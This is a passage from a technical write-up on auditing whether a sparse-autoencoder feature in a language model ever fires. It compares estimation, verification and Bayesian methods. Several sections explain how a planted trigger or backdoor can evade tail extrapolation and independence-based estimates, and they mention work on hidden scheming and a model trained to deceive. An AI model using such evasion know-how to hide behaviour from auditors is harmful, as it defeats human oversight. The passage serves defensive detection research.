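Wu and Hilton tested two forms of extrapolation on the small transformers they used for importance sampling, estimating the probability that a chosen target token gets the highest logit. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 11 or 12, compared with 13 or 14 for assigning every token the same probability.

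Their other method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the whole activation vector:

1. Run $n$ random inputs and record the activation vector from which the model computes its logits.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose a direction and split each vector into a part along it and a perpendicular remainder.
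4. Join every one of the $n$ parts to every one of the $n$ remainders, which gives $n^2$ artificial vectors.
5. Report the share of these on which the target token wins.

Sorting the parts avoids checking the pairs one by one, so 65,536 inputs yield over four billion artificial vectors with little extra computation.

For example, suppose an event occurs when the sum of two independent, normally distributed quantities is high enough. Among 10,000 inputs, the highest value of each quantity will be about 3.9 standard deviations above its mean, but these two values will almost certainly come from different inputs. QLD combines them into a sum that only about 1 real input in 40 million would reach. In general, if an event has probability $p$ and both quantities contribute equally to it, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$ inputs, while plain sampling needs $1/p$.

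This works only if the parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose each part is +10 on 1 document in 10,000, −10 on another 1 in 10,000, and 0 otherwise, and F fires when both are +10. QLD's estimate would average 1 in 100 million. But the parts are also uncorrelated if they are nonzero on the same documents and their signs vary independently, in which case F fires on 1 document in 20,000. If they are never nonzero together, F never fires, and their correlation is still zero.

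Real activations seem to violate independence enough to matter. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy, since more samples would have fixed any error caused by an uneven split.

### Why the usual split fails for a feature

The auditor can't simply replace the target token with F, because of how QLD chooses its direction. Wu and Hilton use the shortest whitened vector that makes the event happen. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the whitened version of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, so that $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\mu}$ for some matrix $A$. F's pre-activation is then

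$$\mathbf{w}_F \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_F = (A^\top \mathbf{w}_F) \cdot \mathbf{h} + \text{constant}$$

F fires when its pre-activation exceeds the threshold, so the vectors that make it fire are all those on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest of them is perpendicular to the boundary and points along $A^\top \mathbf{w}_F$. When QLD splits vectors along that direction, the component along it alone determines F's pre-activation. An artificial vector therefore makes F fire exactly when that component came from a document that made F fire. If $k$ of $n$ documents did, then $kn$ of the $n^2$ artificial vectors will, and QLD returns the empirical frequency $k/n$, which is zero for F.

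Wu and Hilton mention this as an extreme case in which their method has no advantage. It always arises for a feature with a fixed threshold if the auditor uses the activations that the SAE reads, but it doesn't arise for a token, because the target's logit has to exceed the logits of tens of thousands of other tokens, which depend on many directions.

A different split avoids the problem. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the unit vector along $A^\top \mathbf{w}_F$ and $\mathbf{g}$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. Splitting along $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{g})/\sqrt{2}$ gives two uncorrelated parts that contribute equally to F's pre-activation. But the countless choices of $\mathbf{g}$ will give different answers if the parts aren't independent. Bernstein proved that if the values along $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are independent, their sum and difference are also independent only when both values are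 normally distributed. The even split would therefore be exact for such an independent pair only if the feature had a normal tail, which the auditor could have calculated without QLD.

QLD also treats each input as a single vector, but a document has 1,000 vectors, one per token. The auditor could apply QLD to one random token per document and multiply the resulting probability by 1,000 to get an upper limit on the corresponding probability per document.

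### Splitting under a fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu avoid recombination. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies multilevel splitting to activation vectors instead of texts.

GA-AMLS first whitens 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs and adopts a fixed prior for them, which treats each whitened coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution (similar to a normal distribution, but with heavier tails). It then takes 2,000 of the activations and scores each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level, it keeps the top 40%, copies them to restore the population, and gives every vector 900 small random moves that follow the prior and never take its score below the level. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels.

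The estimate is a probability under the chosen prior, and that choice can decide the result. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the prior's tails were and counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. On random hexadecimal strings, the hardest of three input distributions, this happened for 8% of target tokens with their default prior, 50% with somewhat lighter tails and 92% with a normal prior. They tested only 12 tokens per input distribution, and the choice of prior had much less effect on the other two.

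Consider a feature that gives equal weight to 512 whitened coordinates and fires when its value along the encoder direction reaches 10, where one unit is a standard deviation in the original sample. Three priors of the kinds they tried give these firing probabilities:

| Prior | Firing probability |
|---|---|
| Normal | 8 in $10^{24}$ |
| Student-t, independent coordinates | about 1 in 100 million |
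| Student-t, coordinates that become extreme together | 9 in 100,000 |

Finding no firings in an audit of 10,000 activation vectors wouldn't rule out any of these estimates, because even under the last one, the expected number of firings in a sample that size is less than one.

For a feature read linearly from these activations, GA-AMLS only estimates the tail of a single variable's distribution. A generalized Pareto fit estimates that tail from the recorded values, without assuming a prior for the other 511 directions. GA-AMLS could contribute more if the auditor sampled vectors at an earlier layer and ran them through the rest of the network to compute F's pre-activation. But attention draws on earlier tokens, so the prior would then have to describe the activations at many positions jointly.

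### Which method does best depends on the score

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. After a correction fitted to true probabilities, importance sampling ranked first, QLD second and GLD third. QLD's typical error was a factor of 7 to 9, compared with 4 to 8 for the importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS.

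Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the correction. Their loss adds up the distance from the true probability over every value $t$ between the truth and the estimate, with more weight on small values:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two kinds of error cost about the same. At $\alpha = 2$ the formula is almost the Itakura–Saito loss, and an estimate 1,000 times too low costs about 170 times as much as one 1,000 times too high. Lower scores are better:

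| Penalty | Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on low estimates ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

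Importance sampling fell to last place because many of its uncorrected estimates were zero. The size of the gap is not very informative because it depends on $\varepsilon$. GA-AMLS led or tied under the symmetric penalty, and QLD led under the harsher one because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made its results worse. The lead of their own method, GA-AMLS, under the symmetric penalty became less consistent when they left out tokens whose true probabilities were uncertain.

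With the benchmark's budget of 65,536 samples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.6 in 100,000. No true probability in the benchmark is below one in a billion, so using the upper bound as the estimate for every token would give a loss of at most 9.7 under the harsher penalty ($\alpha = 2$). That is better than GA-AMLS on all three models and QLD on two of them. Under the symmetric penalty, the same estimate would give a loss of up to 424 for the rarest tokens. An auditor who mainly fears guessing too low may therefore do better with the upper bound than with extrapolation. Extrapolation is more useful for a best guess, for instance when deciding which of 20,000 silent features to investigate first.

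The uncorrected comparison is more relevant to F, since nobody knows F's true firing probability. The auditor could fit a correction on rare features whose rates are known from a much larger sample, but would have to assume that the errors in F's estimates resemble the errors in theirs. Importance sampling needs inputs that make F fire, and the auditor can read any it finds. Extrapolation gives an estimate without any such input, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in it for cases where searching for one is hopeless.

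### Firings that the tail does not foreshadow

All these methods assume that F's pre-activations on ordinary documents provide information about the documents that make F fire. This assumption can fail when a trigger, such as a secret phrase, makes F fire. F's highest pre-activation might be 5 to 12 units below the threshold in ordinary documents and 9 units above it in documents containing the phrase, with nothing in between. The tail of the ordinary values then gives no evidence of the triggered documents.

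Let $c$ be the share of documents that contain the trigger. Then:

$$P(\text{F fires}) = (1-c)\,P(\text{F fires} \mid \text{no trigger}) + c\,P(\text{F fires} \mid \text{trigger})$$

A perfect fit to the ordinary documents would give the first probability on the right-hand side, say $8.3 \times 10^{-9}$. If 2 documents in 10,000 contain the trigger and it always works, F's true firing probability is about 2 in 10,000, or 24,000 times higher. The audit has a 13.5% chance of including no triggered document. If it includes none, the ten million recorded pre-activations are the same as they would be if the trigger didn't exist, so no calculation on them can detect it.

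Recording pre-activations therefore doesn't lower the guaranteed bound of about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies to any analysis of the 10,000 documents unless the auditor assumes something about how F behaves beyond the observed range.

It is harder to say how often real features behave this way. Bricken and colleagues' nearly all-or-nothing features for one legal phrase suggest that sharp jumps can occur without anyone planting them. For features that respond by degrees, like Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron, near misses in ordinary text would produce activations in the tail, giving extrapolation a fair chance of working.

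Extrapolation can also predict firings that never happen. There is always some activation vector that makes F fire, even if no text produces it. The priors in GA-AMLS give every region of activation space some probability, so the firing probability it tries to estimate is positive even for a dead feature. Partly for this reason, Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs.

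The auditor can check how well tails predict firings across the whole dictionary by fitting a tail to each of the 20,000 silent features, adding up the extrapolated probabilities, and comparing the sum with the Good–Turing estimate. In the earlier example, 400 features fired in exactly one document, and the estimate was about 0.04 firings per new document across all silent features. If the sum is only 0.001, the tails account for a fortieth of the expected firings, and most silent features that do fire probably do so by jumping. A sum near 0.04 would support extrapolation for typical features in this dictionary, but a planted trigger would contribute almost nothing to either total.

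## Bounds and estimates computed from the weights

To show that F's firing probability is exactly zero, the auditor has to prove that F's pre-activation does not exceed the threshold on any input in a stated domain. If the domain is small, the auditor can prove this by running every input. For example, replacing any one token of a 1,000-token document gives about 50 million texts, which an auditor could run. Replacing any two gives more than $10^{15}$, which is too many to run, so larger domains require a calculation that covers many inputs at once.

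### Interval propagation

The simplest such calculation replaces each number in the network with the range of values it could take. Take a feature that reads two numbers, $u$ between 0 and 2 and $v$ between 0 and 3. The weights are 0.5 and −1, the bias is −1.2 and the threshold is zero. The pre-activation is highest when $u$ is as large as possible and $v$ as small as possible:

$$0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0 - 1.2 = -0.2$$

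The feature can't fire on any pair of values in those ranges, including pairs that nobody has tested. If $u$ can be as high as 4, the same calculation gives 0.8. The feature would fire at $u = 4$ and $v = 0$, but the network may never produce that pair, so the calculation doesn't show whether the feature ever fires.

For a whole network, the auditor starts with ranges for the inputs and computes the ranges for each layer in turn. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the upper end of F's range is at or below the threshold, F never activates on inputs within the starting ranges.

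The ranges usually become too wide because interval propagation doesn't account for how numbers vary together. In the example, $u$ and $v$ might both depend on an earlier number $s$ between 0 and 1, with $u = 4s$ and $v = 3s$. The pre-activation is then $2s - 3s - 1.2 = -s - 1.2$, which is at most −1.2. Interval propagation still gives an upper bound of 0.8, because it allows the impossible combination of $u = 4$ and $v = 0$. In a deep network, each layer adds more of these combinations.

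One common remedy is to express each number as a linear function of the inputs, or bound it between two such functions, which would give −1.2 here. The other is to split the domain. If $s$ is at most 0.5, then $u$ is at most 2 and the upper limit is −0.2. If $s$ is at least 0.5, then $v$ is at least 1.5 and the upper limit is −0.7. Both limits are negative, so splitting proves that the value is negative over the whole domain, which the bound computed without splitting could not. The tool that won the 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, combines both remedies. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of splits, so splitting alone doesn't make large networks tractable.

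### A cheap check on the encoder

Raw activation vectors can be long enough to push F over the threshold, but if the SAE takes normalized activations as input, every vector has the same length. Simon and colleagues apply layer normalization to each token's activations before measuring $\gamma$. This shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1. A vector of $d$ numbers then has a length of $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 if $d$ is 4,096.

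A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\mathbf{w}_F \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_F \;\le\; \lVert \mathbf{w}_F \rVert \sqrt{d} + b_F$$

If the right-hand side is at or below the threshold, F cannot fire on any text. The auditor can check a million features this way in seconds. If the model multiplies the normalized numbers by learned factors and adds learned offsets, the auditor first folds those into the encoder weights and the bias.

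The check rarely succeeds. With an encoder direction of length 1 and a bias of −5, the limit is 64 − 5 = 59, and the bias would have to be −64 or lower for the check to succeed. This is because the limit covers a vector that points exactly along the encoder direction, whether or not any text produces one. For activation vectors pointing in random directions, the dot product has a standard deviation of only 1, so a bias of −5 keeps the feature off on all but about 3 in 10 million of them.

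Training is also unlikely to push a bias as low as −64, because features stop learning once they stop firing. Features that never fire start with a bias of zero and also fail the check.

### How far sound verification has scaled

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Applying a sound method to F requires tracking ranges of possible values through the model's attention components, which are harder to bound than ReLU. Attention gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. The conversion, called softmax, makes each weight depend on every score.

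Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to compute the exact lowest or highest value of such an average when each score has a known range. To find the highest, their method sorts the tokens by how much they contribute, sets the scores of the top few to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and tries every cut-off. They also proved that no sound method using only the separate score ranges can give a tighter limit, so any improvement requires information about how the scores vary together.

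They tested it on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Each image is divided into 16 patches that serve as tokens. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which a verifier could prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. CROWN is a standard method based on linear expressions.

| Allowed change per pixel | CROWN | With the exact softmax calculation |
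|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |

The improvement is large, but the certified share still drops sharply as the domain widens. More tokens also make verification harder. In tests on artificial attention problems, the share that the new method certified fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. F's documents have 1,000 tokens, and each position can hold any token in the vocabulary, which is a much larger change than slightly brightening a pixel.

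The vision transformers in the competition's benchmarks were also small, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, over 100,000 times fewer than Gemma-2-9B. Kaulen and colleagues report that the team that proposed these networks deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization with a simpler alternative. The tasks allowed each pixel to change by 1/255. The competition also included an image network with 138 million parameters, but it had no attention, and some of its tasks changed only a single pixel.

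Rounding can also undermine a proof. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but most of their experiments used ordinary floating-point numbers. An auditor who obtained an upper limit of −0.0001 for F would have to allow for rounding before calling the feature dead.

#### Proofs about a whole input distribution

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements about every possible input to 151 tiny transformers, whereas most verification covers a small neighborhood of one input. Each transformer had one attention layer and about 8,000 parameters, and had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

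There are only about 17 million inputs, so Gross and colleagues could find each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. They also found that the models solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. They used this to write shorter proofs that check fewer cases. Where they could not explain part of a model, they assumed the worst possible behavior for that part.

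| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyze the model's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A short proof with a cruder limit on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but its upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%, when the true rate is 0.08%. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would typically support an upper bound of about 0.14% with 95% confidence. For an auditor concerned with rare events, the proof's certainty would hardly make up for its looser bound. In the last row, worst-case assumptions about several unexplained parts combine to give a bound that is true but useless.

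Later work has extended the approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed limit. F is a poor candidate for this approach because nobody has an explanation of what it responds to. If the whole computation leading to F is treated as unexplained, F will almost certainly fire in the worst case.

#### Proofs about responses to one prompt

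*BEAVER* (2025) acknowledges that researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible because of their size. It avoids part of the problem by fixing the prompt. The verifier explores possible responses and their probabilities, and returns guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response has a given property. These bounds tighten as the verifier runs and hold whenever the user stops it.

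An auditor could apply the same idea to F if the audit distribution were the model's responses to one prompt. Each complete response on which F does not activate would lower the upper limit by that response's probability. To reach a bound of 3 in 10,000, the auditor would need to find such responses with a total probability of at least 99.97%. If the model gave equal probability to two tokens at just 30 points in a response, there would be about a billion equally likely responses, and the auditor would have to run nearly all of them. Running 10,000 random responses and finding no activation would give the same bound, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

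### Cumulant propagation

An auditor can also compute an estimate from the weights without any samples, by approximating how each number in the network is distributed rather than bounding its range. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU to each number.

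Their method tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for a pair of numbers. The third measures asymmetry. A normal distribution has no third or higher cumulants, so these describe how far a distribution departs from normal. A version that tracks only means and covariances works as follows:

1. Start with the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs. In the paper, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
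2. At a weight matrix $W$, replace $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ with $W\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU, treat each unit's incoming value as normally distributed and calculate the mean and variance of the output.
4. For each pair of units, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is positive and the probability that the second is positive. This is an approximation that works well when the covariance is small.
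5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. At the end, use the resulting distribution to estimate how often the final value exceeds the threshold.

Suppose $u$ and $v$ in the interval example are now the ReLU outputs of two independent standard normal inputs. Each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The pre-activation, $0.5u - v - 1.2$, then has a mean of −1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so zero is 2.14 standard deviations above the mean. Approximating the pre-activation as normal gives a firing probability of 1.6%.

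The true probability is 0.46%, so the estimate is more than three times too high. Adding the third cumulant worsens the estimate to −0.9%, which is impossible. The method works badly here because a sum of two ReLU outputs is far from normal. In a wide network, each value is a sum of hundreds of small contributions and is usually much closer to normal. Wu and colleagues also found in their tests that tracking more cumulants reduced the error in wide networks but could increase it in narrow ones.

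### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues compared cumulant propagation with ordinary sampling on networks with random weights. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, their best versions generally had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and in some cases over 100 times lower. With two hidden layers, the error was around 1,000 times lower. With eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order gave worse results than sampling. Cumulant propagation's error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling. The advantage was generally smaller when measured in running time instead of arithmetic operations, because parts of the code were inefficient.

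For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that each final unit output 1 if its incoming value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. An SAE feature with a fixed threshold fires by the same rule. They tracked three cumulants, which took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples.

With that many samples, plain sampling becomes worse than always guessing zero once the true probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities around 2 in a million, 100 times below that limit. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to be that accurate, more than 1,000 times as many as it had. Cumulant propagation remained the best method down to probabilities around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, none of the methods did much better than guessing zero.

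A comparison with two other methods shows that the advantage comes partly from using the third cumulant and partly from computing the cumulants from the weights. One method, much like the GLD method, estimated the mean and variance of the final values from samples and fitted a normal distribution. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better. Computing all three cumulants from the weights did better still.

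However, the scoring gives little protection against wrongly implying that F is dead, the error an auditor fears most. If F can fire, a guess of zero makes this error, but its relative error is 100%, the same as for a guess of twice the true value.

### Why this does not yet apply to F

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate, which the true probability may exceed. The paper's theorems bound the average squared error over random weights, for networks of fixed depth as the width grows. They do not bound the error for a particular network, and an unusual set of weights could make the estimate arbitrarily bad.

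A language model's weights are unusual in this sense because training selected them to work together. Wu and colleagues used gradients from cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate another. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, possibly because the method's accuracy has been established only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the inductive step. The center expects the inductive step to be much more difficult.

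The method is also hard to apply to F because it starts from an input distribution with a known formula, and the auditor's documents are samples from a source with no formula. The auditor could instead start from the mean and covariance of activations measured at an earlier layer, but those measurements would not reflect a trigger missing from the documents. The method would also have to handle attention, which the tested networks do not have.

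### Presuming independence when a trigger may be present

Cumulant propagation treats most of the possible relationships between a network's numbers as absent, because there are far too many to track. This is a form of the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. QLD makes a similar assumption when it recombines uncorrelated parts of activation vectors.

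There is a good argument for accepting this assumption in an audit. Any estimate far below 1 in 10,000 from 10,000 documents has to assume something, and this assumption can be corrected. If the auditor finds that two quantities are related, they can recalculate with that relationship included. The method also doesn't require finding an input that makes F fire, which may be practically impossible. If somebody has planted a trigger, its mechanism is in the weights even if none of the documents contain the trigger, so analyzing the weights could reveal something that no calculation on the recorded activations can.

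The argument against assuming independence is that a planted trigger is a relationship between units that somebody created on purpose. Consider a feature that adds up contributions from 400 units. On ordinary inputs, the contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, so their sum has a standard deviation of 1. The feature fires if the sum is 8 above its mean, which has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ under a normal distribution. Suppose somebody then adjusts the network so that a trigger, present in one input in a million, raises every contribution by 0.05. Each contribution shifts by only one standard deviation, but the sum rises by 20 and the feature fires.

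The true firing probability is now one in a million. But the trigger is so rare that it raises the variance of the sum only from 1 to 1.0004, so an estimate based on the exact mean and variance would hardly change. Including the exact third cumulant would raise the estimate only to about $10^{-15}$, which is still about a billion times too low.

The estimate would be accurate if the auditor treated inputs with and without the trigger separately, but that requires finding the mechanism first. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part. They expect that identifying the structure will require a record of training or, if an adversary chose the weights, information about how the adversary chose them. If the trigger entered through the training data, that data and intermediate versions of the model might give an auditor enough of a record.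 If somebody edited the weights directly, that person may be the only one who has the record.

In a related objection, a commenter discussing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by former Alignment Research Center researcher David Matolcsi, notes that hidden scheming doesn't contribute to a model's performance, so an automated method would have to explain it reliably without wasting effort on the many other things that don't affect performance either. The commenter sees no way to do this. The same difficulty would apply to a trigger that almost never occurs in training.

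The center's broader conjecture, which Hilton calls the "matching sampling principle," is that a calculation using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Even if this is true, it would not be enough for F. Sampling 10,000 documents will probably miss a feature that fires on one in a million, so a method that only matches sampling may miss it too. The auditor needs the much larger advantage that Wu and colleagues found for rare events, on networks that somebody may have designed to defeat the method.

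It seems reasonable to use independence-based estimates for natural features once someone has tested them on trained models, but not as evidence against a planted trigger. An estimate that is too high could also be informative. If it gave F a firing probability of 1 in 100 but F never fired in 10,000 documents, the estimate would be wrong, and the relationship it left out would be a clue to what keeps F off.

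## A worked audit of one silent feature

The order in which an auditor applies these methods to F matters, because some choices are valid only if the auditor makes them before seeing the results, and an easy check can make a more demanding one unnecessary.

### Before the second run

The auditor first writes a protocol that specifies the model and SAE versions, a threshold of zero, and the document as the unit of counting. The audit distribution is a named snapshot of a web corpus, from which the auditor draws 1,000-token documents independently. The protocol also specifies F and requires a second sample of 10,000 fresh documents.

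The auditor next tests the recording script. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that software can pass every test because the tests are too easy or because the checker misses failures. A script that skipped F would also produce only zeros. Suppose F's encoder direction has length 1 and its bias is −5. The auditor adds ten units of the encoder direction to the activation vector at one token, which raises F's pre-activation by 10, and checks that the script records a firing. If it doesn't, the first sample's zeros can't be used as evidence, and the auditor has to repeat that run.

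### The bound and the correction for selection

The script works, and F does not fire on any document in the second sample. Its highest pre-activation in either sample is −1.4. With 95% confidence, F fires on at most 3 in 10,000 documents from this source.

This bound needs no correction for the million features in the dictionary, because the auditor named F in the protocol before the second run. If the auditor had picked F afterwards from the 20,000 features that were silent in the first sample, the bound would be 12.9 in 10,000. For a claim about every silent feature based on the first sample alone, it would be 16.8 in 10,000. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post about a model trained to deceive, addresses the same problem by reporting 43 features that pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among all the features tested.

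If F had fired on one document in the second sample, the bound would be 4.7 in 10,000. The auditor would then study that document instead of trying to prove F dead.

### A proof, then a search

The quick check on the encoder gives an upper limit of 59 for F's pre-activation, which doesn't rule out F activating. If the limit had been at or below zero, F would be dead and the audit could have ended. Current methods can't prove a tighter limit for a network this large, so the auditor moves on to a search.

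The second sample also supplies features for calibrating the search. Suppose 260 of the 20,000 features that were silent in the first sample fire in the second. The auditor picks 60 at random from those whose highest pre-activation in the first sample was close to F's. A colleague runs the same search on these 60 features and F, without knowing which one is F. The search makes all 60 calibration features fire but fails on F. This result gives 95% confidence that the search can make at least 95% of features like those 60 fire.

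If the search had found only 40 of the 60, it would miss about a third of such features, and its failure on F would be weak evidence. The auditor should then improve the search on other features and calibrate it again on new ones.

### Whether to use importance sampling

The auditor has no text that makes F fire and no reason to think F fires only on a particular kind of text. Without one of these, no proposal distribution can improve on the guaranteed bound from plain sampling, so importance sampling isn't justified yet.

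The search record could still justify multilevel splitting on text generated by a language model. If F's pre-activation climbed steadily during the search and stopped just below zero, splitting might push it above zero and estimate how often that happens. If it stayed near −5 throughout, splitting would have no intermediate increases to build on. The auditor should then use the remaining budget on more ordinary documents or on a separate sample of the most concerning inputs, such as long agent transcripts.

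### If a text makes F fire

Suppose the search had succeeded on F. The auditor would then do the following:

1. Run the text again with the same model and SAE. If F fires again, F isn't dead, and any probability based on the belief that it might be dead no longer applies.
2. Keep the bound of 3 in 10,000, which the search result doesn't contradict.
3. Find the tokens that matter and test them in natural sentences. If F fires on those sentences, they may be enough to give it a label.
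4. Use those sentences to build a proposal distribution and estimate F's firing probability by importance sampling, drawing half the documents from the audit distribution as a safeguard.
5. Compare the model's output on these texts with its output on similar texts that leave F silent. If a short, arbitrary phrase turns F on and also changes the model's behavior, the auditor should treat it as a possible backdoor. How often the phrase occurs in the corpus then matters less than who knows it.

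### Adding a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method of Zhao and colleagues, lets the auditor combine the silent sample with a partial prior belief about F. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples of such beliefs. An engineer might be 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain state, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001.

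The first kind suits F. Let $t$ be the auditor's prior confidence that F is dead. The method's formula then simplifies, and after $n$ silent documents the confidence that F's firing probability is at most $p^*$ is at least

$$\frac{t}{t + (1-t)(1-p^*)^n}$$

The worst case is a live F that fires just more often than $p^*$. If it fired much more often, it would probably have done so already, and if it fired less often, it would satisfy the bound. For 10,000 documents:

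| Claimed upper limit $p^*$ | Confidence if $t = 0.9$ | Confidence if $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 52% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the sample barely changes the auditor's confidence, so an auditor who reports "90% confidence that F fires on at most one document in a million" is basing that figure almost entirely on the prior.

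A strong prior can reduce the testing needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how far self-driving cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical answer is 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, the distance falls to 69 million miles, but with only 10% prior confidence it rises to 476 million. The reduction for F is similar with $t = 0.9$, where about 750,000 silent documents, instead of 3 million, would give 95% confidence in a limit of one in a million.

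The auditor can defend a starting probability of 90% that the feature is dead only if they already know it was silent in the first sample. Only 2% of the dictionary was silent in that sample, so a feature picked at random has at most about a 2% chance of being dead. Starting from 2%, 10,000 silent documents give only 5% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000. Because the 90% figure already uses the first sample, only the 10,000 fresh documents count toward $n$.

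The second sample offers some support for a high figure. The 260 features that fired fit the earlier mixture of 19,600 dead features and 400 that each fire on 1 document in 10,000, which predicts about 253. But if those 19,600 features each fired on 1 document in 10 million, they would add only about 20 to the expected count, too few for the auditor to tell the difference. It would be more honest to claim 90% confidence that F fires on at most 1 document in 10 million than that it is dead, and the table would hardly change.

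The choice matters more in a very long audit. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that no amount of testing will support a limit below the one in the prior belief, because that belief doesn't favor any lower rate.

#### Doubts about independence

The formula assumes that the documents are independent trials. Salako and Zhao let the assessor put a probability $\phi$ on the possibility that failures cluster together. As the number of tests without a failure grows, confidence in the limit approaches

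$$\frac{t}{t + (1-p^*)\phi}$$

and can't go higher. With $t = 0.9$ and a 5% doubt, the ceiling is 94.7%, however many documents the auditor runs. The silence would fit a dead feature, but it would also fit a set of trials so strongly correlated that they amount to a single trial. Only other evidence can separate the two, such as the websites the documents came from and whether the recording script works.

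If the assessor believes only that the failure rate is very low, not that it is zero, a long enough run without failures lowers confidence in the limit on that rate. Even a very reliable system should fail eventually, so the longer the tests find no failures, the more likely it seems that something is wrong with them.

#### Predicting future silence

The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this conservatism as "relative, not absolute". They also stress that the worst-case prior isn't what the assessor believes.

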